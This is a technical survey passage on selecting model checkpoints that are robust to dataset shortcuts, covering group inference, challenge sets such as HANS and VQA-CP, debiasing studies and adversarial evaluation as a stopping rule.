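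Ghaznavi and colleagues ran the same training with true group labels for selection. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.4% with inferred environments and 89.4% with group labels. The corresponding figures were 85.3% and 84.6% on CelebA, and 82.1% and 83.5% on UrbanCars, a set of car images. Inferring the groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

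Selecting by inferred environments can even work better than selecting by group labels when the labels are incomplete. In another experiment, Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two shortcuts, the colour and the style of a small picture placed below the main one, and labelled only the style. Selecting by inferred environments gave higher accuracy on the worst combination of the two shortcuts than selecting by the style labels. Selecting with labels that omit a shortcut can favour a model that still uses it.

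#### Why the method failed on text

The method did not work on CivilComments and MultiNLI, and Ghaznavi and colleagues declared both outside its scope. For each class, they measured how much the share of minority examples differed between the two environments. The average difference was 28.7 points on the datasets with strong shortcuts, but 0.8 points for the rarer class of CivilComments and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two MultiNLI classes. When the environments are this similar, worst-environment accuracy is little more than a noisier version of worst-class accuracy.

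Ghaznavi and colleagues explain this by arguing that the attributes in these two datasets don't predict the label, so the model's last layers retain little information about them. That is doubtful for negation, since 76% of MultiNLI pairs with a negation word are contradictions. But only 7% of pairs have one, so negation does little to predict labels across the whole dataset.

Because negated entailments are rare, two environments also can't differ much in their share of them. If the environments split the entailments into equal halves and one half held every negated entailment, the shares would be 4.4% and 0%. A difference of 1 or 2 points is still poor separation, but less of a failure than the comparison with 28.7 suggests. When Ghaznavi and colleagues used true group labels for selection, their training method reached 75.1% on MultiNLI's weakest group and 68.0% on CivilComments', compared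 with 64.8% and 61.2% for ordinary training. The retraining step therefore works on text, and the weak point is inferring the groups used for selection.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

For natural language inference, a developer can build a biased model more deliberately by training a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise, on the training set. Because the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, this classifier can beat guessing only by using patterns in how workers wrote the hypotheses. The developer runs it on the validation set and marks the pairs it gets wrong as the hard subset. The developer then compares the candidate checkpoints, which read both sentences, by their accuracy on that subset.

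The MultiNLI counts show a weakness in this plan. Suppose the classifier uses only negation words. It would predict "contradiction" when one is present and "entailment" otherwise, since that is the most common label among the remaining pairs. On the 206,175 training pairs, it would make 127,641 errors. Only 3,513 of these, or 2.8%, would be counterexamples to the negation shortcut, compared with 1.7% of the full dataset. Nearly all the other errors would be pairs without a negation word, which give this classifier no information.

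Sorting the errors by type solves the problem in this example. The entailments and neutral pairs that the classifier misclassifies as contradictions are exactly those with a negation word (1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs). Tsirigotis and colleagues' cells would therefore recover both weak groups, while a single hard subset would mix them with other examples. A real hypothesis-only classifier picks up many word patterns, so its cells would be less pure, but a developer should still keep the types of error separate.

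Sorting examples with a hypothesis-only classifier can't expose the word-overlap shortcut, because the classifier isn't given the premise. It would get some HANS-like counterexamples wrong and others right for reasons unrelated to word overlap. To find these counterexamples, the biased model has to take both sentences as input but ignore word order. A developer would need to suspect that word overlap matters before choosing such a model, and could then mark the overlapping pairs directly with a short program.

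### The circularity of choosing a biased model

Inferring groups doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but it does require an assumption about which mistakes a weak model makes. An ordinary model stopped early may just be wrong about difficult examples. Only about 2% of the errors that Just Train Twice collected on MultiNLI came from the weakest group, so candidates scored on those errors would be judged mostly on the other 98%.

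The biased model also needs its own stopping point. Bardenhagen and colleagues fix it at one epoch, but an epoch is about 4,800 images on Waterbirds and more than 200,000 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. Since BERT's in-distribution accuracy on MultiNLI levels off after about three epochs, a model stopped after one may already have learned much more than the shortcuts. Tsirigotis and colleagues tune the biased model's training length along with other settings. But each version of the biased model creates different cells, so a score may rise only because the cells have become easier.

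The criterion no longer serves its purpose if the biased model becomes too accurate. If that model gets every validation example right, all the error cells are empty. The remaining cells are the classes, so the lowest cell accuracy is the worst-class accuracy.

Tsirigotis and colleagues saw a milder version of this on CIFAR-10 images in which the type of corruption was a shortcut. Across many hyperparameter settings, their criterion had a correlation with group-balanced test accuracy of 0.82 when the biased model was a linear classifier on frozen features, and 0.69 when they trained the whole biased model on the labels, which let it fit the training set. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

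#### Labelling mistakes

An accurate biased model also collects labelling mistakes, since it "fails" on an example whenever it gives the right answer and the label is wrong. Suppose a share $m$ of the hard subset has wrong labels and there are only two classes. If a checkpoint's true accuracy $a$ is the same on all of the subset, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,(1-a) = m + (1-2m)\,a$$

With $m = 0.2$, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6. If $m$ is above 0.5, the better checkpoint gets the lower score.

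That can happen even with fairly clean data. Suppose 4% of the labels in a validation set of 10,000 examples are wrong. A biased model that gives the truly correct answer 85% of the time has 1,780 apparent errors, of which 340, or 19%, are labelling mistakes. A model that is truly correct 97% of the time has 676 apparent errors, of which 57% are labelling mistakes. Mislabelling matters more for inferred groups than for class accuracy, because bad labels are concentrated in the inferred groups. Yang and colleagues did not study mislabelling in their benchmark.

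#### A preference for different errors

The biased model scores zero on its own errors by construction, so any model that makes different errors scores higher on those examples, even one that guesses. Counting the examples that the biased model gets right as well prevents a guessing model from winning, but models still gain an advantage from making different errors than the biased model. If the biased model is an early checkpoint of the same run, a later checkpoint could score higher than its neighbours just because its errors differ more from those of the early checkpoint.

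Finally, the validation set has to contain counterexamples. One of Tsirigotis and colleagues' tasks uses photographs of coloured objects, and some combinations of colour and shape occur only in the test data. Even true group labels don't improve selection there, because the validation set has no counterexamples on which to score a candidate. The MNLI development set has so few HANS-like counterexamples that the score on them would be very noisy even with a perfect biased model.

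### Linear connectivity between models

A developer can also compare the candidates' weights. Juneja and colleagues found that BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI form two clusters separated by a barrier in the loss, and that the smaller cluster relies more on word overlap. To use this for selection, a developer would fine-tune many models, find the clusters and discard the less robust cluster. Finding the clusters doesn't require a challenge set, and Juneja and colleagues got a similar result when they measured loss on the training data alone.

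They first measure the height of the barrier between two models:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\left[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta_\alpha$ is the weighted average of the two models' weights. A bump can go unnoticed if the loss around it is lower than at the two ends. They therefore use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any section of the line between the models. In practice, they measure the loss on 512 examples at steps of one tenth along the line, repeat this for every pair of models, and group the models with small gaps between them.

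Cluster membership is a much better predictor of accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict plain word overlap than sharpness, a common measure of how quickly loss rises when the weights change slightly. But avoiding the worse cluster gains little because it contains only 12 of the 100 models. Choosing at random from the larger cluster instead of from all 100 raises expected accuracy on these pairs from about 28% to 30%, while the best model reaches 55%. Accuracy within the larger cluster has a standard deviation of 11 points, and cluster membership can't be used to choose among the models in it.

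The developer also has to know which cluster is better. On MNLI, the smaller cluster is less robust, but on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one of 48 models was separate from the rest, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Even on MNLI, which cluster does better depends on the test. Models in the cluster that relies on word overlap tend to do better on the HANS pairs that contradict the phrase-based shortcut, perhaps because they haven't learned enough grammar to use that shortcut.

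In-distribution accuracy could identify the better MNLI cluster, since the larger cluster averages half a point more on the development set. But if accuracy is enough to identify the better cluster, the clustering may be unnecessary. On QQP, the larger cluster's in-distribution F1 was 0.879 and the smaller cluster's was 0.872, and even the best model in the smaller cluster scored well below the larger cluster's average. A developer who chose the QQP model with the best validation score would probably have avoided the smaller cluster without any clustering.

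Each comparison of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning the QQP models took about 500 more. The plain distance between two models' weights gave similar clusters and would take far less compute. Both measures are better suited to ranking whole runs than epochs, since the clusters came from finished models with different seeds. At most, they offer a way to discard some bad seeds when fine-tuning BERT.

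## Challenge sets as selection data

If a challenge set exists for a shortcut, a developer can score every checkpoint on it and keep the best, without inferring groups or comparing weights. HANS has 15,000 pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcuts, compared with about 18 in the MNLI development set. But a model tends to get examples from the same template right or wrong together, so a challenge set can contain much less information than its size suggests. Once a developer has picked a checkpoint by its HANS score, that score is no longer an independent test.

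### Choosing checkpoints on part of a challenge set

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) measured how much this changes the choice. They trained eight models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and SNLI together, with ten seeds each. For the pretrained models, they saved a checkpoint every 500 batches, which gave 117 checkpoints over about two epochs. They scored the models on three standard development sets and twelve challenge sets, including HANS and six "stress tests" that each target one difficulty, such as numerical reasoning, antonyms or spelling errors.

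The standard deviation of BERT-base's final accuracy across seeds was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.5 on HANS and 3.8 on the numerical stress test. Even within a single run, neighbouring checkpoints could differ widely in accuracy on the numerical test, while the MNLI curve stayed smooth.

To see whether a standard set and a challenge set prefer the same checkpoints, Zhou and colleagues calculated a rank correlation along training:

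$$\mathrm{Corr}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{Spearman}\left[(a^i_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T},\ (a^j_{t,s})_{t=1}^{T}\right]$$

Here $a^i_{t,s}$ is the accuracy on dataset $i$ of checkpoint $t$ from seed $s$, $T$ is the number of checkpoints and $S$ is the set of seeds. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the checkpoints rank in the same order on both datasets and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlations were above 0.95 among the three standard sets but low between standard sets and challenge sets, especially for the stress tests on numerical reasoning and word overlap.

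Accuracy on all three standard sets rises during training, and that alone would produce some of the correlation between them. A challenge set would also correlate with them if its accuracy rose as steadily, so a low correlation means that its accuracy did not.

The researchers then randomly split each challenge set into 80% for selection and 20% for testing. For each BERT-base run, they compared the checkpoint that scored best on MNLI with the one that scored best on the 80%. The table gives mean accuracy on the remaining 20%, in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

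| Test set | Selected on MNLI | Selected on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 (1.6) | 64.3 (1.5) |
| Numerical stress test | 41.1 (3.5) | 48.2 (2.6) |
| Word-overlap stress test | 59.9 (0.9) | 66.0 (2.7) |
| Antonym stress test | 62.9 (1.6) | 67.2 (1.8) |
| Hard subset of SNLI | 80.9 (0.3) | 81.0 (0.5) |
| Mean of all twelve | 64.6 | 67.2 |

This is oracle selection, since both parts of a challenge set come from the same distribution. The gains are therefore rough estimates of the selection gap under the usual rule, which is nearly 3 points for HANS and about 7 for the numerical test. With ten seeds, the standard error of the HANS difference is about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

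The gap can be larger in longer runs. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for ten epochs. The checkpoints with the lowest validation loss averaged 52.2% on HANS. Without early stopping, the average was 64.8%, and accuracy on MNLI was also slightly higher. The researchers had noticed that later epochs did better on their test sets, but decided that their validation data didn't justify using those epochs.

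Selecting on the challenge set did not reliably make results more consistent across seeds. The standard deviation fell on five of the twelve sets and rose on seven. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models trained from different seeds differ on these tests, whichever checkpoint the developer takes from each run.

That is a problem for a researcher who wants to report one reliable number, but a developer can exploit it. If the accuracies of ten runs follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, picking the best seed as well as the best checkpoint would add another 2.3 points on HANS.

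### How much information a templated set contains

Why do scores on some challenge sets vary so much between seeds? Either the answers to individual examples are unstable, or many answers change together. Zhou and colleagues separated the two. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the model answers example $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. It is a random variable because the answer can depend on the seed. Accuracy on $N$ examples is the average of the $C_i$, and the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms:

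$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance, and every pair of different examples appears twice. Separating those two kinds of term gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)}_{\text{independent variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)}_{\text{covariance}}$$

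If the examples were unrelated, the second term would be zero and the first would shrink as $N$ grows. For BERT-base on HANS, nearly all the variation comes from answers that change together, since the square root of the covariance is 1.51 points and the square root of the independent variance is 0.10 points.

These figures also show how many unrelated examples would vary as much as HANS does. Let $\bar v$ be the average of $\mathrm{Var}(C_i)$ over the examples. The independent variance is then $\bar v / N$, and $n$ unrelated examples of the same kind would have a variance of $\bar v / n$. Setting that equal to the total variance gives

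$$n_{\text{eff}} = N \times \frac{\text{independent variance}}{\text{total variance}} \approx 30{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{1.51}\right)^2 \approx 130$$

Because Zhou and colleagues rounded their figures to two decimals, the result could be anywhere from about 120 to 145. The same calculation for other sets gives the last column of this table, where the standard deviations are in percentage points:

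| Dataset | Examples | Standard deviation across seeds | Independent part | Equivalent unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 5,500 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 130 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 60 |
| Hard subset of SNLI | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1,800 |
| EQUATE, natural sources | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1,100 |

EQUATE tests reasoning about quantities, and the part in the table comes from real text such as news. By this measure, its 1,384 pairs are worth about eight times as much as the 30,000 in HANS.

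Individual answers are about as stable on HANS as on MNLI, with an average variance per answer, $\bar v$, of about 0.03 on both. Unlike MNLI, HANS has groups of examples built from the same template, which share their grammar and much of their vocabulary. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples in template order, the examples from each template formed a clear block.

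In one of the pairs with the highest covariance, the two examples have little in common except that each hypothesis repeats a complete clause from the premise. In the first, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer." In the second, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager." Their covariance was 0.278, the largest value that ten runs can produce, so five of the ten models must have got both examples right and the other five both wrong.

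A checkpoint's HANS score is still precise. For a fixed checkpoint with 62% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 points, provided the new examples come from the same templates. The covariance reflects real differences in which constructions each run learned to handle, not measurement noise. A developer who cares about exactly those constructions can rank checkpoints with far fewer than 30,000 examples.

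A developer can go wrong by treating the score as a measure of general robustness. Suppose one template supplies 1,000 of the 30,000 pairs and a checkpoint goes from 0% to 80% on it. HANS accuracy rises by 2.7 points, as much as the average gain from selecting on HANS, even if nothing else has improved. Developers should therefore look at accuracy by template as well as overall. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report both variance terms and build challenge sets with more varied grammar and vocabulary. They advise against using these sets as benchmarks, because the sets are easy to overfit.

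### Ranking models from ten examples

A developer may not need a full challenge set if a few examples can show what a model has learned about a construction. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) tests how well ten labelled examples from the target data rank models that perform about equally well on the training distribution.

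Accuracy on the ten examples is the simplest criterion. Singhal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of confidence and with measures based on attributions. An attribution method, such as SHAP, scores each input word for its contribution to the model's answer. They then averaged or compared the scores of particular words. One measure is the average score of the swapped words in a pair of questions, such as "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and the same question with "good" and "bad" swapped. Another is the score of the first word in HANS sentences that begin with words such as "unless". These measures should indicate how closely a model follows the shortcut, and the model that follows it least ranks highest.

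They made four versions of RoBERTa-base for PAWS and five versions of RoBERTa-large for HANS, most of them by adding small amounts of target data to the training data. They drew ten examples 400 to 500 times and counted how often each criterion put a pair of models in the right order, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Ranking criterion | PAWS | HANS, unbroken stretches | HANS, complete phrases |
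|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best attribution measure | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Confidence in the model's answer | 9.2 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Probability of the correct label | 34.9 | 20.2 | 38.9 |

Plain accuracy did almost as well as the best attribution measures, which differed for each column and relied on knowledge of how the challenge set was built. Measures that didn't use this knowledge were much less reliable. One that compares the highest attribution in each sentence got 65.9%, 69.2% and 50.6%. The table shows the best of several measures, but a developer with only ten examples has no good way to find out which one will work. Singhal and colleagues recommend accuracy when the developer doesn't know the shortcut in detail.

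Singhal and colleagues describe ranking models by confidence as close to random. That is fair for HANS, but on PAWS the more confident model was the less accurate one in more than 90% of pairs. A shortcut that keeps a model confident while it is wrong would have this effect. The poor results for the probability of the correct label, which they don't explain, are harder to understand, because a more accurate model would normally give correct labels higher probabilities.

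Ten examples rank models more reliably when the models' accuracies are further apart. On PAWS, the researchers also compared two RoBERTa models with an ELECTRA model and a DeBERTa model. Accuracy on ten examples ranked pairs correctly 55% of the time when their true accuracies differed by about 2 points, and 64% to 77% of the time when they differed by 9 to 11 points. The attribution measures were more consistent but not more trustworthy. One measure always ranked some pairs correctly and others incorrectly, whichever ten examples it used.

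On a synthetic task, testing two models with accuracies of 95% and 98% on ten examples ranked them correctly only 58% of the time. Ties partly explain this, since both models get all ten examples right in about half of all draws if their errors are independent. An attribution measure built for that task separated the models every time.

Ten challenge examples are enough to discard a checkpoint that has learned only the shortcut, but ranking neighbouring checkpoints takes more because their accuracies are usually close. A developer would need about 900 examples to rank checkpoints with 80% and 83% accuracy correctly 95% of the time if their errors were independent, and fewer if the checkpoints make many of the same mistakes.

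### Tuning on the test set

Splitting a challenge set, as Zhou and colleagues did, keeps the test sentences out of checkpoint selection, but not the templates behind them. Results on the 20% held out for testing therefore show how the model handles new sentences of a familiar kind. Many researchers did not split the set at all, because challenge sets usually come as a single file with no development set.

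Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, studied how this practice affected a benchmark for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They presented the practice as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

The VQA-CP benchmark targets models that guess the answer from the first few words of the question. Its designers grouped questions by those opening words and by the answer, then assigned whole groups to training or test. As a result, an answer that is common in training for "Is there a…" tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost every method that Teney and colleagues reviewed used the test set to choose settings or checkpoints.

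To show how such a score can mislead, they built deliberately useless methods. One ignores the image and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. Another takes a trained model and rules out its top-scoring answer. A third, more like the published methods, penalises the model for giving the right answer when the image has been replaced by a random one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

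| Method | Yes/no questions, test | Other questions, test | All questions, test | All questions, held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, rare ones favoured | 83.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model, best answer ruled out | 82.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Penalty, tuned on "other" test questions | 75.1 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
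| Penalty, tuned on all test questions | 83.9 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

The "other" category excludes yes/no questions and questions with numeric answers. On yes/no questions, random answers beat every published method in the comparison, the best of which scored 72.8%.

The last two rows are most relevant to selection. Both use the same method, but the last row uses a stronger penalty, chosen because it gave the highest score on the whole test. Compared with the weaker penalty, it gains 4 points on the test, loses 5 on held-out training data and does worse on the "other" questions, which are hard to get right by guessing. Tuning on the test set has rewarded the model for reversing its training answers. Such tuning can also reward stopping too early. Teney and colleagues point out that if random guesses beat a trained model, the best-scoring checkpoint may come from before training has had much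 effect.

#### The same problem on HANS and PAWS

Rajič and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to reverse a word-overlap shortcut. They trained BERT-base on MNLI with focal loss, $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. When $\gamma = 0$, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A higher $\gamma$ reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies correctly with confidence, which should give counterexamples more influence. The HANS figures below are averages over the three shortcuts and five runs, with early stopping on MNLI.

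| $\gamma$ | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | HANS overall | Hard subset of MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 11.2 | 54.9 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.2 | 73.5 |

Selecting on the contradicting pairs alone would lead a developer to choose $\gamma = 10$ and get a model that answers "non-entailment" to most pairs, whether or not the premise supports the hypothesis. Selecting on overall accuracy leads to $\gamma = 5$, because half of HANS fits the shortcut and a model that always gives the same answer can't score above 50%. Selecting on the lower of the accuracies on the two halves also leads to $\gamma = 5$ and penalises the reversal more heavily.

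PAWS gives less protection against checkpoints that always give the same answer. Most of its Quora pairs are not paraphrases, so a program that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 69%, about twice the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on QQP. A developer who selects on PAWS should average the accuracies of the two classes or use the lower one.

#### What debiasing papers did

Researchers working on debiasing, or training models to avoid known shortcuts, have often tuned on the same data they use to report results. To compare focal loss with published methods, Rajič and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by accuracy on HANS and acknowledged that they were following earlier papers. Their best setting scored 65.2% without early stopping, 0.5 points more than ordinary training.

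Picking the highest-scoring $\gamma$ could produce a gain of that size by itself. Each average over five runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so if all five non-zero values of $\gamma$ were equally good, the highest average would still be 0.4 to 0.5 points too high on average. Choosing among many checkpoints on the same items inflates the reported gain in the same way.

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) took more care with tuning. Their method trains a small model and a large one together, so that the small one picks up the simplest patterns, and uses only the large one for testing. They tuned its main setting, $w$, which controls how much the small model's own loss counts, on development sets drawn from the same distributions as their challenge tests. For natural language inference, they took the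 MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and used those from the matched half for development and those from the mismatched half for testing.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals some information about the test distribution. To limit the effect, they used one value, $w = 0.2$, for every experiment, from handwritten digits to questions about images. This leaves much less room for overfitting than tuning $w$ separately on each test, but they still needed examples from the challenge distributions to choose that value.

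Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, reused settings from earlier papers where these existed and otherwise tuned on in-distribution accuracy. Tuning on in-distribution accuracy keeps the challenge set out of selection, but that accuracy may not reflect robustness. The earlier researchers may have tuned the reused settings on the same challenge set, in which case it still influenced selection.

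### Original, mixed and oracle development sets

A developer could try to avoid both problems by selecting models on a mixture of datasets. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one behind Just Train Twice, compares three kinds of development set for a BERT-base model trained on MNLI. The original set is MNLI's own development set. The mixed set adds development data from the other test datasets. The oracle uses each test's own development set to choose a separate model for that test. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

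| Test set | Original | Mixed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| SICK (image and video captions) | 54.2 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| DNLI (other language tasks recast as inference) | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| SNLI | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.4 | 83.5 |

The oracle beats the original set by 2.5 points on DNLI and by 0.8 on average. The mixed set gets all the oracle's gain on SciTail, but little of it on DNLI and SICK. Liu and colleagues saw so little difference between the original and mixed sets that they used the original set for the rest of their experiments, where the oracle would have required too many resources.

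Nearly all of these are general-purpose datasets, and they include neither HANS nor the stress tests. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the gains of 3 to 7 points that Zhou and colleagues found on challenge sets. It fits the evidence from milder shifts, where in-distribution accuracy is usually a reasonable guide and better selection data can't add much.

Pooling also weights the datasets by size again. If a developer adds 500 HANS pairs to the 9,815 MNLI development pairs, HANS makes up less than 5% of the total. A 10-point gain on HANS then raises the pooled score by about half a point, and a loss of about half a point on MNLI would cancel it. Scoring each dataset separately and taking the average or the lowest score avoids this, though the developer then has to decide how much each dataset should count.

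### Selecting on one shortcut and testing on another

To keep checkpoint selection from inflating the final score, a developer can select on a challenge set for one shortcut and test on a set for a different one. For example, they could select on HANS and test on the hypothesis-only hard subset of MNLI. If the chosen checkpoint also does better on the MNLI subset, that improvement can't come from tuning to HANS's templates. However, this method produces a robust model only if robustness to one shortcut correlates with robustness to the other.

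In the focal loss experiment, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 5 increased accuracy on HANS by 7 points but reduced accuracy on the hard subset by nearly 2. Selecting on the hard subset would have meant choosing $\gamma = 0$, which had the worst HANS score. Both differences are larger than variation between runs would explain.

Liu and colleagues tested this more broadly by training BERT-base on MNLI with methods that each target one shortcut: word overlap, patterns in the hypothesis alone, or sentence length. For each shortcut, they first trained a simple model that can use only that shortcut. "Reweighting" then gives less weight to training examples that the simple model gets right, while "product" combines the two models' predictions during training, so that using the shortcut does less to reduce the main model's training loss. The figures are medians of three runs, in percent.

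| Training | HANS | SNLI, hypothesis-only hard subset | MNLI, misleading surface patterns | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Overlap, product | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis, product | 63.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Length, reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 80.3 |
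| Length, product | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 80.9 |

A developer who picked the best of these on HANS would get the model with the lowest score on surface patterns, while picking by surface patterns would give the lowest score on HANS, 7 points below ordinary training. The surface-pattern set has only about 370 examples, so its scores have a standard error of more than 2 points and the exact order is uncertain. But the two methods that help most on HANS clearly don't help on either of the other challenge sets.

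Work by Mendelson and Belinkov suggests one reason why gains on one challenge set don't carry over to others. They trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal representation of a sentence pair, whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time for an ordinary BERT model trained on MNLI, and 93.6% of the time for a debiased model whose accuracy on overlapping HANS pairs had risen from 39% to 75%. Across methods, the more robust models tended to make the shortcut easier to detect. They may have learned when to override word overlap instead of learning to do without it, which would not help against a different shortcut. Accuracy on a challenge set can't distinguish these two possibilities because it measures only the model's answers.

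The best evidence that gains can carry over comes from Clark and colleagues. They tested on HANS with the settings they used for the hypothesis-only hard subset, without tuning on HANS. Averaged over ten runs, their method raised accuracy from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but lowered it by 1 point on MNLI. If their runs vary as much as those of Zhou and colleagues, the gain on HANS is about five times its standard error. A model built specifically to ignore hypothesis-only patterns did better on the hard subset (79.8%) but reached only 62.2% on HANS.

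The method that carried over makes the general assumption that shortcuts are simple patterns, while the one that didn't targets a single shortcut. Both results are about training methods, but a developer who uses HANS to rank the checkpoints of one run has less reason to expect a benefit on other challenge sets, because Zhou and colleagues also found low correlations between most pairs of challenge sets over the course of training.

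If several shortcuts matter, one checkpoint may not be enough. Liu and colleagues combined the predictions of their three reweighted models, one for each shortcut. The combination scored 72.5% on HANS, higher than any of the three models, and matched or slightly beat ordinary training on the other three columns of the table. It takes three times as much computation to run as a single model.

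## Adversarial evaluation as a stopping rule

A challenge set tests for shortcuts somebody has already thought of. Adversarial evaluation starts from ordinary validation examples and searches for small changes that make the model fail, so a developer doesn't have to identify the shortcut first. Developers of image classifiers use it to decide when to stop training, with good results. It is harder to use with text, where changing a single word can change the correct answer.

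### Adversarial accuracy and attack success

Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that a model answers correctly under every allowed change to the input. For checkpoint $c$ and $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

$$A_{\text{adv}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in \Delta(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f_c(x') = y_i\right]$$

where $f_c(x')$ is the checkpoint's answer to input $x'$, and $\Delta(x_i)$ contains $x_i$ and every allowed variation of it. One wrong answer anywhere in $\Delta(x_i)$ makes the whole example a failure.

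*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) describes a BERT model, fine-tuned on film reviews, that correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched the prediction to positive, although the advice to the reader is the same.

An attack is a program that searches for such changes. Its success rate $S$ is the share of correctly answered examples for which it finds a change that makes the model fail. If accuracy on the unaltered examples is $A$, the adversarial accuracy measured with that attack is

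$$A_{\text{adv}} = A\,(1 - S)$$

The attack success rate alone is a poor selection criterion because it excludes examples that the model got wrong before the attack. A checkpoint with 90% accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has an adversarial accuracy of 45%. Another with 60% accuracy and a 30% success rate has an adversarial accuracy of 42%, but would be selected for its lower success rate. A model that always answers "entailment" has a success rate of zero, because no attack can change its answer.

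Measured adversarial accuracy is also only an upper bound on the true value. If a sentence has ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, it has more than $10^{17}$ variations. An attack tests only a tiny fraction of them, so it may miss one that the model gets wrong.

### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

The best evidence for stopping on adversarial accuracy comes from images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images:

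$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\left(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Adversarial test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this decline robust overfitting. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, further training lowered adversarial accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

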